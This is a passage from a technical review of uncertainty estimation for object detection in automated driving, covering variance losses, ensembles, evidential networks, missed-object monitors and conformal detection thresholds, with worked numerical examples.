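The first term penalizes errors, but less when *σ* is large, and the second term penalizes a large *σ* directly. For a fixed error *r*, the derivative of the loss with respect to *σ*² is zero at *σ*² = *r*², so the best *σ* equals the size of the error. Across many similar examples, the best *σ*² is their mean squared error. The network learns *σ* from its errors, so the training data doesn't need uncertainty labels.

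The network can lower this loss by raising *σ*, without improving its estimate. Suppose it places a pedestrian two metres from the true position with a *σ* of 0.5 metres. The loss is 8 − 0.69 = 7.31. If *σ* rises to 2 metres and the box doesn't move, the loss falls to 1.19. At a *σ* of 10 metres the loss is back up to 2.32, so raising *σ* helps only up to a point. Moving the box to half a metre from the true position, with *σ* still at 0.5 metres, would reduce the loss further, to −0.19, but the network may not yet have learned the features it needs to do that.

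Inflating *σ* also weakens the pressure to correct the box. The gradient of the loss with respect to *μ* is (*μ* − *y*)/*σ*², so in this example its size drops from 8 to 0.5. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve with almost no noise. With plain squared error, the network fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. With the variance loss, it still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million, and predicted a wide band of uncertainty that covered the error. The regions that the network fitted early had a small *σ* and dominated later training, while the hard regions had less and less influence. On a dataset about the movement of objects, the network effectively ignored the most important examples, which contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

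The same could happen to half-hidden pedestrians in fog in a driving dataset. Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by *σ*^(2*β*), a factor that training treats as a constant. With *β* = 0 this is the original loss, and with *β* = 1 the estimate *μ* trains as it would under squared error. They found that *β* = 0.5 was generally the best compromise. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that, at a minimum, a network with a variance output should predict the mean no worse than one without it. Its training method keeps the variance term from influencing the mean. Both methods are still used as baselines, for instance in *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data.

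Researchers usually describe the predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty. This is justified only if the network fits the data well, because the loss does not distinguish errors caused by poor fit from errors caused by noise. The loss also does not constrain *σ* for inputs unlike any in the training set, so a low variance in an unfamiliar kind of fog may be unreliable.

### Telling parked cars from moving ones

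Predicting a variance takes little enough computation to be used on a real car. In *Taming Perception Jitter*, Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026) used the predicted variance to stop their research vehicle from braking for parked cars. A detector's box for a parked car shifts a little from frame to frame, especially when other cars partly hide it. The tracker registers the shifts as movement, the prediction stage extends that movement into the vehicle's path, and the planner slows or stops the vehicle. The usual remedy is to ignore speeds below a threshold, but some parked cars appeared to move at several metres per second.

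The researchers added variance outputs to CenterPoint, a lidar detector that was already part of the vehicle's Autoware driving software. A separate module collects up to ten successive boxes for each object and divides them into an earlier and a later group. It then computes

*z* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *m* is a group's mean position, *s*² is the average variance predicted for its boxes, and *n* is the number of independent observations. Successive boxes are not independent, because the same occlusion can push several of them in the same direction. The researchers therefore set *n* to 1 for each group, however many boxes it contains. They calculate *z* separately for the two horizontal directions and classify the object as moving if the larger value exceeds a threshold, initially 1.96. For a static object, the module sets the velocity to zero and averages the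 position.

If a car's mean position shifts by 0.5 metres and *σ* is 0.3 metres in both groups, *z* is 1.18 and the car counts as parked. With a *σ* of 0.1 metres, the same shift gives a *z* of 3.54 and the car counts as moving. Under ideal assumptions, a threshold of 1.96 wrongly classifies a static object as moving 5% of the time along one axis. Taking the larger of two independent scores raises this to almost 10%. The assumptions don't hold exactly, so the threshold needs tuning by hand.

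On nuScenes, the *z*-test did no better than a simple speed threshold. Its average precision for vehicles was 0.94, against 0.95 for the threshold, and both methods scored 0.98 for pedestrians. Schröder and colleagues explain that nuScenes contains two clearly separate groups, objects that hardly move and objects at normal urban speeds. Their own road recordings also contain a "jitter band" of objects with substantial apparent speed but a low or moderate *z*. A speed threshold classifies these as moving, while the *z*-test rejects many of them. The researchers report substantially fewer false detections of movement and unnecessary stops on the road, but the drives had no ground-truth labels, so they could not measure an error rate.

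The variance outputs also affected detection. On nuScenes, mean average precision, which averages accuracy over classes, fell from 0.591 to 0.556. On the team's own small dataset, it rose from 0.375 to 0.478 after pretraining on nuScenes. The researchers suggest that the loss helped by giving less weight to noisy or occluded examples. Seitzer and colleagues warn about this same mechanism, but it seems to have been useful here.

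Calibration was worse on the team's road data, where the calibration error for positions was 0.138, compared with 0.056 on nuScenes. Roughly half of the increase came from extending the detector's range to 100 metres. The predicted sideways spread was consistently too small, which inflates *z* and can make a parked car seem to move. The variances for speed and heading were so poorly calibrated that the researchers left them out of the test.

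The opposite mistake, treating a moving object as stationary, is more dangerous. With a *σ* of 0.3 metres, an object has to shift by 0.83 metres between the two groups before it counts as moving. At ten frames per second, the groups are half a second apart, and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in that time, so the module would set this person's speed to zero. The planner would still receive an updated position but would not predict that the person will continue into the road. Schröder and colleagues saw no such mistakes on their drives. They argue that moving objects tend to be in clear view, which keeps their variance low, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in fog is an exception.

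### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. On the road, each network processes the same image, and engineers use the disagreement between their outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The networks should agree when the training data determine the answer, but otherwise the random differences between them can show up in their outputs.

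Monte Carlo dropout obtains varied answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each pass through the network switches off a different selection, and the spread of the results indicates uncertainty, as disagreement does in an ensemble.

For class probabilities, the total uncertainty splits neatly in two. Let *p*ₘ be the distribution from member *m* of *M*, and let *p̄* be their average. Then

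*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*.

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero if all members give the same distribution and grows as they diverge, so researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

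Suppose four members estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian and not a cyclist, with entropy in nats (units based on the natural logarithm):

| Members' probabilities | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so a single score could not distinguish them. In the first row, every member rates the image as ambiguous, with a probability near 0.5. In the second, some members give probabilities near 0 and others near 1, which suggests that more training data could resolve the disagreement.

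The last row shows the main weakness. Both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero even if the object is really a delivery robot and all four networks have learned the same wrong association. Networks that share training data and design can easily make the same mistakes. The first row could reflect sensor noise, but four networks that have rarely seen a pedestrian in fog might also all give values near 0.5.

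Uncertainty about position can be split in a similar way. If each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means. Four members that place a pedestrian at 19, 19, 21 and 21 metres, each with a *σ* of 0.5 metres, have a total variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 square metres, most of it from disagreement between the members. In practice, disagreement may also reflect poor sensor data. *Real-Time Evaluation of Perception Uncertainty and Validity Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that the spread of an ensemble's boxes on KITTI was positively correlated with their error and was also related to distance and occlusion.

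When the ensemble members are detectors, the software has to work out which of their boxes describe the same object. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) groups boxes that have the same class and overlap sufficiently. The final box is a weighted average of the group, and the spread within the group gives its uncertainty. The final score is the highest score in the group multiplied by the share of members that contributed a box, so an object that two out of five members find with a top score of 0.8 gets 0.32. This works better than averaging the scores, which ignores the members that found nothing. On Cityscapes, the D-ECE was 10.4% with the scaled score and 14.1% with the average.

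The lidar ensemble in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* has four members and keeps a box only if at least three detect the object. A member that misses the object counts as a score of zero, so any object detected by only three has an epistemic uncertainty of at least 0.25. The software discards objects that only two members detect before calculating their uncertainty, even though disagreement is greatest when the members are evenly split.

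Grouping becomes harder in crowded scenes. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that this made estimates from dropout and ensembles mostly overconfident on nuScenes, and that extra passes did not help.

Cost is the other obstacle. Five complete networks need about five times the computation and memory of one. Yang and colleagues reduce this with detectors of the DETR family, in which an encoder first processes the image and a decoder then searches it with a set of learned queries, each of which can find one object. A common training method uses several groups of queries and discards all but one afterwards. GroupEnsemble keeps five groups and runs them side by side. The researchers compared it with dropout and an ensemble in the decoder, and with a hybrid that adds dropout to GroupEnsemble:

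| Method | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog | D-ECE, clear | D-ECE, fog | Decoder time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.8% | 17.1% | 10.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 10.9% | 14.6% | 18.4 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 19.3 | 17.5 | 9.8% | 12.1% | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 10.4% | 14.4% | 18.4 ms |
| Hybrid | 21.4 | 19.1 | 10.4% | 14.0% | 18.4 ms |

Probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) combines accuracy with the quality of the class and position uncertainties, and higher values are better. The single detector scores low partly because it outputs no position uncertainty. The ensemble had the best calibration, and the hybrid had the best PDQ. The fog was simulated on clear images.

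A conventional ensemble would need more resources than these figures suggest. All five members shared one encoder, so the ensemble had 89 million parameters, compared with 43 million for the single detector and about 216 million for five separate ones. The shared encoder also limits the uncertainty the ensemble can detect. If the encoder loses the pedestrian's faint outline in the fog, every decoder works from the same incomplete features, and the members may agree that the street is empty.

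### Evidential networks

Evidential networks aim to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance in a single pass. The network outputs a non-negative number *e*ₖ for each of *K* classes, called the evidence for that class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

*α*ₖ = *e*ₖ + 1,  *S* = Σ *α*ₖ,  *p*ₖ = *α*ₖ/*S*,  *u* = *K*/*S*.

Here *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k* and *u* is the uncertainty. The share *e*ₖ/*S* is the belief in class *k*, and all the beliefs plus *u* add up to 1. With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and *u* is 1. With evidence of 49 for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5, but *u* is only 0.02. The network can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from plentiful but conflicting evidence, which would look identical in an ordinary score.

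*Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the position of a box. The detector YOLOv8 represents the distance to each edge of a box as a distribution over 16 bins. Ev-YOLO treats the bins as classes and collects evidence for each, so every edge gets its own *u*. Its loss rewards evidence for the correct bin, and an additional term penalizes evidence for the others. The researchers capped the weight of this penalty at 0.1 because at full weight it flattened the distributions and training collapsed.

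They trained Ev-YOLO and the ordinary detector on KITTI and tested both, without further training, on nuScenes and on MUSES, a dataset recorded in adverse weather. They measured how well the uncertainty of a box's position separated correct boxes from wrong ones:

| | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, ordinary detector | 91.0 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| mAP, Ev-YOLO | 86.3 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| AUROC, ordinary detector, entropy | 79.1 | 82.8 | 88.5 |
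| AUROC, Ev-YOLO, entropy | 94.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| AUROC, Ev-YOLO, *u* | 93.1 | 95.3 | 93.5 |

Error ranking improved considerably, but accuracy on KITTI fell by almost five points. The entropy of Ev-YOLO's bins ranked errors better than *u* on all three datasets. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the training method than from *u* itself, as the researchers also conclude. The AUROC of 98.2 on MUSES is of limited value because it only covers boxes that the detector outputs, and the detector was close to useless there, with an mAP of 6.7.

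Ev-YOLO's class scores had a calibration error of 0.0012 on MUSES, compared with 0.1539 for the ordinary detector. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues caution that part of this low error comes from Ev-YOLO's tendency to be underconfident, and note that they did not recalibrate the ordinary detector. Underconfidence is a known problem in evidential detection. According to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), Durasov and colleagues found that standard evidential losses don't transfer directly to detectors, because background is so much more common than objects that the scores of real detections are too low.

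In *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, Hammam (2026) uses a Dirichlet output for camera images and treats a low *S* as a sign of an object outside the training classes. He also estimates epistemic uncertainty by adding random variation to the network's internal features. In his tests on public benchmarks, the Dirichlet output reduced overconfident misclassifications, and the two components together identified unfamiliar objects effectively without reducing segmentation accuracy.

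### Does evidential training measure ignorance?

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) argues that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Each training image has one label. A network can learn from many such labels how often an ambiguous shape turns out to be a pedestrian, but no label specifies how sure the network should be of that frequency. The loss function therefore has to determine the value of *S*.

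One type of loss scores only the average prediction, *α*ₖ/*S*. Suppose half of a set of similar shapes in the data are pedestrians and half are cyclists. Networks with *α* = (1, 1) and *α* = (50, 50) then have the same expected loss, ln 2 (about 0.693), although their values of *u* are 1 and 0.02. The training data can't determine which value of *u* is right.

The other type averages the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. For a labelled class *y*, this gives *ψ*(*S*) − *ψ*(*α*ᵧ), where *ψ* is the digamma function, close to a logarithm for large values. The expected loss is 1 for *α* = (1, 1) and 0.698 for *α* = (50, 50), and it falls further towards 0.693 as the evidence grows. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so the loss is lowest when the distribution puts all its weight on the single best set of probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty then vanishes, even if the network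 has seen few examples.

Developers prevent this collapse with a regularizer, an extra penalty on large amounts of evidence. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) works out the best distribution in this case. If the penalty has weight *λ* and measures the distance from the no-evidence distribution, and the true class frequencies are *q*ₖ, the optimum is

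*α*ₖ = 1 + *q*ₖ/*λ*,  so that  *u* = *K* / (*K* + 1/*λ*).

With two classes and *λ* = 0.1, *u* is 0.17 for every input. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples. Ev-YOLO's penalty differs slightly because it exempts evidence for the correct class, but the minimum of its expected loss also depends only on the label frequencies and *λ*.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that early in training, gradients vanish where the network outputs no evidence, so it can't learn from the examples where it most needs correction.

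Defenders of the method have replied in two ways. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search-engine clicks, accepts the theoretical criticism but treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic. Real networks train on finite data and stop before they reach the optimum. With early stopping and a penalty that keeps the distribution spread out, *u* can be a reasonable proxy for ignorance, though the loss doesn't guarantee it. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the rule *α*ₖ = *e*ₖ + 1 from variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian probability, and presents this as a justification of the usual design. Even if the derivation is sound, it doesn't by itself show that *u* shrinks as relevant training data accumulate.

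The heuristic view fits the results from driving better. Ev-YOLO's *u* ranked boxes well, so a planner could use it to decide which ones to check. But nothing in its training supports reading *u* = 0.17 as a particular amount of missing knowledge, and engineers would have to retest its ranking for each new detector and set of conditions.

### Belief over sets of classes

In an evidential network, any belief that doesn't go to a single class goes to all of them together. Random-set networks can also assign belief to groups in between. For the half-hidden person, such a network might assign

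- 0.5 to {pedestrian},
- 0.4 to {pedestrian, cyclist},
- 0.1 to {pedestrian, cyclist, road sign}.

These numbers are called masses and add up to 1. The belief in a class is the mass assigned to that class alone. Its plausibility is the total mass of all sets that contain it. Here the pedestrian has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, while the cyclist has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much of the evidence remains undecided. If the planner needs ordinary probabilities, the software can divide each mass equally among the classes in its set, which gives about 0.73 for the pedestrian, 0.23 for the cyclist and 0.03 for the road sign.

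The masses are useful because they show which classes the network can't separate. A car may be able to respond safely to "pedestrian or cyclist" without knowing which it is. However, the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes give 1,023 non-empty sets, so a practical network with many classes has to use a selection of them. The network also learns its masses from labels, so they need the same checks as any other estimate.

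Evidence from driving is still limited. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* that a random-set network for a racing car correctly classified 75.5% of 184 test images of the track ahead, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network.

### Distance from the training data

Software can also detect unfamiliar inputs without changing the network's predictions. Just before its output layer, a detector represents each object as a feature vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers record where the training objects' vectors lie, and on the road the software measures how far a new object's vector is from them. A large distance indicates an unfamiliar object, so the distance measures epistemic uncertainty.

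A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of the data into account:

*d*² = (*z* − *m*_c)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*_c).

*z* is the new vector, *m*_c is the average vector for class *c*, and *C* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first feature gives a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but the same deviation in the second gives a distance of 10. The software uses the smallest distance to any class. Other versions fit a probability density to the features or measure the distance to the nearest stored examples.

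Distance-based methods need little computation. For the Mahalanobis distance, the car only needs to store the class averages and one matrix. A nearest-neighbour search needs the stored examples, and 100,000 vectors of 256 numbers take up about 100 megabytes. But both methods produce a distance rather than a probability, so engineers still have to choose a threshold using held-out data. The distance also leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, because a shape half hidden by a van may be very familiar and still impossible to classify.

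The method depends on the network preserving features that distinguish unfamiliar objects from its known classes. Training favors features that separate the known classes from one another and does little to preserve others. If a detector represents a delivery robot only as an upright object of a certain height, the robot's vector may lie among those of pedestrians, and the distance will be small even though the robot is unfamiliar.

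A related measure, the energy score, is computed from the raw class outputs and is often interpreted as a rough indication of density. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024), it did not locate unfamiliar regions accurately, even though the network had trained with artificial unfamiliar examples. Dropout and ensembles, which were trained without such examples, did worst. The comparison relies on visual inspection of sample images, so it is only weak evidence of how the methods rank in general.

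### The methods compared

The results in the last column come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only the dropout and ensemble figures come from the same experiment.

| Method | Training | Computation on the road | Uncertainty it claims to measure | Result on driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | One network with a variance loss | One pass, a few extra outputs | Aleatoric | Position calibration error of 0.056 on nuScenes and 0.138 on the team's own data (Schröder and colleagues) |
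| Deep ensemble | Several networks | One pass per network, then grouping of boxes | Epistemic from disagreement, aleatoric from average entropy | D-ECE cut from 11.8% to 9.8% in clear weather, at five times the decoder time (Yang and colleagues) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Several passes or parallel copies, then grouping | As for ensembles | D-ECE cut from 11.8% to 10.9%, at 1.7 times the decoder time (Yang and colleagues) |
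| Evidential network | One network with an evidential loss | One pass | Epistemic, though critics dispute this | AUROC raised from 79.1 to 94.4 on KITTI, mAP down from 91.0 to 86.3 (Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues) |
| Random-set network | One network with outputs for sets of classes | One pass | Epistemic, including which classes it can't separate | Accuracy of 75.5% against 67.9% on a small racing dataset (Manchingal and colleagues) |
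| Feature distance or density | Statistics of a trained network's features | One pass and a distance calculation | Epistemic | Energy score, a related measure, located unfamiliar regions poorly (*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*) |

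## Missed objects: errors with no estimate attached

The estimates described so far apply only to what the perception system reports. A box has a score, a coordinate has a variance, and a matched object has an interval. A pedestrian the detector misses has none of these, so even well-calibrated estimates of this kind cannot indicate the miss to the planner.

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 80 of them, draws another four boxes around bins and lamp posts, and gives all 84 boxes a score of 0.95. Since 80/84 is 0.952, the scores are almost perfectly calibrated. The 20 pedestrians it missed don't enter the calculation. If the test set had contained 500 pedestrians and the detector had found the same 80, the measured calibration would be the same.

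Calibration concerns *P*(object | box), the probability that a reported box contains a real object. The miss rate is 1 − *P*(box | object), and neither number determines the other. Conformal intervals can also leave out missed objects. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, and the intervals contain the true distance for 90% of those 80. The intervals then cover only 72 of the 100. In a graph whose nodes are detected objects, the 20 missed pedestrians have no nodes or edges, so the graph contains no uncertainty estimate for them.

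Ramanagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, noted that confidence estimates can't directly flag missed objects. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, make the same objection to uncertainty estimates for detectors. The objection is hard to dispute for estimates attached to outputs, but it remains an open question whether some trace of the missed pedestrian survives elsewhere in the system, where another method could use it.

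### Where detectors lose objects

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects through two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both start with a large number of candidate boxes, adjust their edges, score them and delete overlapping ones. With a score cut-off of 0.3, they missed 28.8% and 32.7% of the objects in COCO images. The misses arose at these steps:

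| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved a good box away | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Every well-placed box scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A well-placed box got the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A worse box with a higher score displaced a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

An object given the wrong class still has a box, so the planner can avoid it. In the largest group, a well-placed box existed but the classifier rejected it. Faster R-CNN's first stage, which looks for regions likely to contain an object of any class, had picked out the right region in all of these cases. Miller and colleagues suggest that a region with a high first-stage score and no final box could serve as a warning.

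Both detectors are old, and the share of misses from each cause depends on the images. In pictures from robots exploring underground, background rejections accounted for 83% to 95% of the misses. Still, the results suggest that many missed objects produce some signal inside the network.

### Keeping the faint boxes

The simplest way to use that trace is to lower the score cut-off so that a low-scoring pedestrian detection still reaches the planner, but many false alarms would reach it too. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) gives examples in which false alarms rise sharply when the cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.05.

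Conformal methods can set the cut-off from held-out images. In one version, from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), an image counts as a failure if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are real objects. A guarantee about the count alone doesn't ensure that any box is in the right place, because ten boxes on a blank wall would satisfy the rule for an image with ten pedestrians.

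Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use a stricter loss, the fraction of objects in each image that have no matching box. If *R* is the average loss over *n* held-out images and *α* is the permitted miss rate, they choose the highest cut-off for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The second term allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 images and an *α* of 0.2, *R* can be at most 0.192.

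They applied this to the detector YOLOv8x, separately for each kind of weather in DAWN, a set of about a thousand traffic images. The average miss rate stayed below 20% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single cut-off for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. In BDD100K, a cut-off from clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and getting back to 20% meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than a planner can brake for.

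Taylor and colleagues therefore propose to fix the price in advance. If avoiding one miss is worth *λ* false alarms, keeping a box that is real with probability *p* has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and dropping it costs *λp*. The software should keep the box if

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*).

With *λ* = 10, the cut-off is 0.09. The rule needs calibrated probabilities at the low end, where boxes are least like clear examples. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near this cut-off were real rather than the expected 9%, so the rule would delete some boxes worth keeping. The planned evaluation of the method is not complete.

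Lowering the confidence cut-off cannot recover an object if the detector produced no candidate box for it. Even at a cut-off of 0.001, YOLOv8x missed 11% to 18% of the objects, which sets a minimum for its miss rate.

### A probability for every cell

Dense maps, such as the bird's-eye-view grid, give every cell a probability of being occupied, so they don't depend on candidate boxes. *OCCUQ* (2025) adds a small uncertainty module to a network that builds such maps in 3D from several cameras. *ReliOcc* (2024) evaluates maps that also give each cell a class, measuring their calibration and how well their uncertainty identifies misclassified cells.

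In a dense map, a missed pedestrian appears as a wrong number instead of a missing one, so a comparison with labelled data can reveal the error. Averaging over cells may hide it again. On a map of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, a pedestrian seen from above covers about five of the 40,000 cells. If every frame contains one pedestrian, a map that gives zero everywhere misses them all but has an ECE of only 5/40,000, or 0.000125. The network that Kängsepp and Kull tested does find pedestrians, yet it had a higher ECE over cells, 0.00035 before recalibration. A low calibration error over cells is therefore poor evidence that a map misses few people.

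### The probability of an undetected object ahead

A planner choosing a speed needs to know whether something may be on the next stretch of road, which no single cell can tell it. Kängsepp and Kull propose that perception should report, next to its list of objects, the probability that a given region contains an object missing from the list. They derive it from FIERY, a network that turns images from six cameras into a bird's-eye-view map. They trained FIERY on the pedestrians in nuScenes, because it makes too few errors on vehicles for a reliable check of calibration. The calculation has four steps:

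1. Find clusters of cells with raised probabilities and fit a two-dimensional normal distribution to each. These are the detected pedestrians.
2. Take a region ahead of the car, in their test 10 by 20 metres, and remove the cells occupied by detected pedestrians.
3. Add up the probabilities of the remaining cells.
4. Divide by five, the typical number of cells under one pedestrian, and cap the result at 1.

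The cell probabilities can be added because the probability that at least one of two independent cells is occupied is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂, and the last term is negligible when both probabilities are small. The sum is then divided by five because the five cells under one person are not independent. If the region's 800 cells average 0.0005, the sum is 0.4 and the region has an 8% chance of containing an undetected pedestrian, although no single cell has a high probability. In fog, slightly higher values in many cells could raise the total enough to justify slowing down.

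The raw probabilities were too low in most of the range, with an ECE of 0.011. Correcting each cell separately with isotonic regression improved the map but raised the region's ECE to 0.069 and made its probabilities too high. One plausible reason is that the correction was fitted to all cells together, while people are rarer on the road directly ahead than on the pavements beside it. A second correction, fitted to the region probabilities, reduced the ECE to 0.003.

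These figures rest on only 30 undetected pedestrians in the region across 4,096 test frames, a rate of about 0.7% if each was in a different frame. A system that always reported zero would then have an ECE of 0.007, which is better than that of the raw probabilities. Even after correction, the error of 0.003 is two-fifths of the rate being estimated. Kängsepp and Kull call for more data and add that the probabilities are too high for safe driving, because FIERY spreads its pedestrians over too large an area. They also leave unfamiliar conditions for later work. A planner needs the probability they estimate, but the experiment doesn't yet show that the estimate rises in frames with an undetected pedestrian.

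### Networks that predict misses

Introspection methods train a second network to predict when a detector will miss an object. The training labels come from running the detector on annotated images and recording its misses.

Early methods looked for specific clues that a detector had missed an object. Ramanagopal and colleagues compared detections in successive frames and in the two images of a stereo camera. An object detected in one image but not the other is a suspected miss, which a classifier then checks. This method cannot flag an object missed in both images. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (*Did You Miss the Sign?*, 2019) looked for missed traffic signs in regions where the detector's internal features were active but the detector produced no box.

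Yang, Chen and colleagues found that more than 28% of misses involved none of the common causes, such as occlusion or small size. They therefore trained a network to learn from images what a given detector tends to miss and to draw a box around each object it may have missed. On KITTI, the network found 88.1% of the missed objects with a precision of 82.0%, or about 19 false boxes for every 88 correct ones. They built their dataset from images that contain misses, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary driving, where many frames contain none. The network is in effect a second detector. Combining it with the first reduces misses, but objects that both overlook still have no uncertainty estimate.

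More recent monitors usually give one warning for a whole frame. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines features from four depths of the detector's network. The monitor's AUROC for separating frames with a missed object from frames without one ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across two detectors and two datasets. AUROC was highest for DETR on KITTI, but at the chosen threshold that monitor failed to flag 21% of the frames with a miss, compared with 6% for a simpler monitor with a lower AUROC.

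Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, describe a monitor that compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels, and rejects the image if the two disagree. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted COCO images, up from 64.3% in all images. The monitor rejects images on which the detector would probably do badly, but it doesn't find the people the detector missed. A moving car can't discard the scene in front of it, although it can slow down.

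The newest result, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), is for the lidar detector CenterPoint. It reduces the detector's early features to five statistics per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and feeds the statistics from four successive frames to a small network. The network predicts whether CenterPoint has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. On nuScenes, its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. Predicting misses from CenterPoint's highest score was worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore more high scores.

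An AUROC of 0.704 is too low for an alarm. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also has to flag 76% of the frames without one. Misses occurred in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, so that setting gives about 870 correct warnings and 3,870 false ones. The warnings also don't identify the missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a lightweight supporting signal to be used with other evidence. Such monitors need separate audits in conditions unlike their training data.

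### How far away detection can be trusted

An empty stretch of road in the planner's map means more at 20 metres than at 150. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, a paper at the CVPR conference in 2026, measure where it stops meaning much. For an object at distance *x*, let *y* be the overlap of the detector's box with the real object, multiplied by the box's score. If no box touches the object, *y* is zero, so misses count in full. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is

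PCD = max {*x* : *P*(*y* > *y*₀) > *p*₀},

the farthest distance at which the quality exceeds a threshold *y*₀ with a probability above *p*₀. To estimate it, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the mean of *y* over distance and divide the distances into segments with different variances. They then assume that *y* follows a normal distribution around the curve.

Suppose the threshold *y*₀ is 0.5. At 40 metres, *y* has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds the threshold 98% of the time. At 60 metres, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so *y* exceeds the threshold only 69% of the time. A planner that requires 90% can rely on the detector at 40 metres but not at 60, even though the mean at 60 metres is still above the threshold.

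The tests used 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a closed road, in daylight and at night, with and without artificial rain. In clear daylight, the segmentation network Mask2Former had a PCD, averaged over many thresholds, of 107 metres for the car but only 24 for the pedestrian. At night in the rain, the detector GLIP had a PCD of 37 metres for the car and DyHead had 22, although DyHead had the higher average precision, which doesn't reflect where along the road the failures occur.

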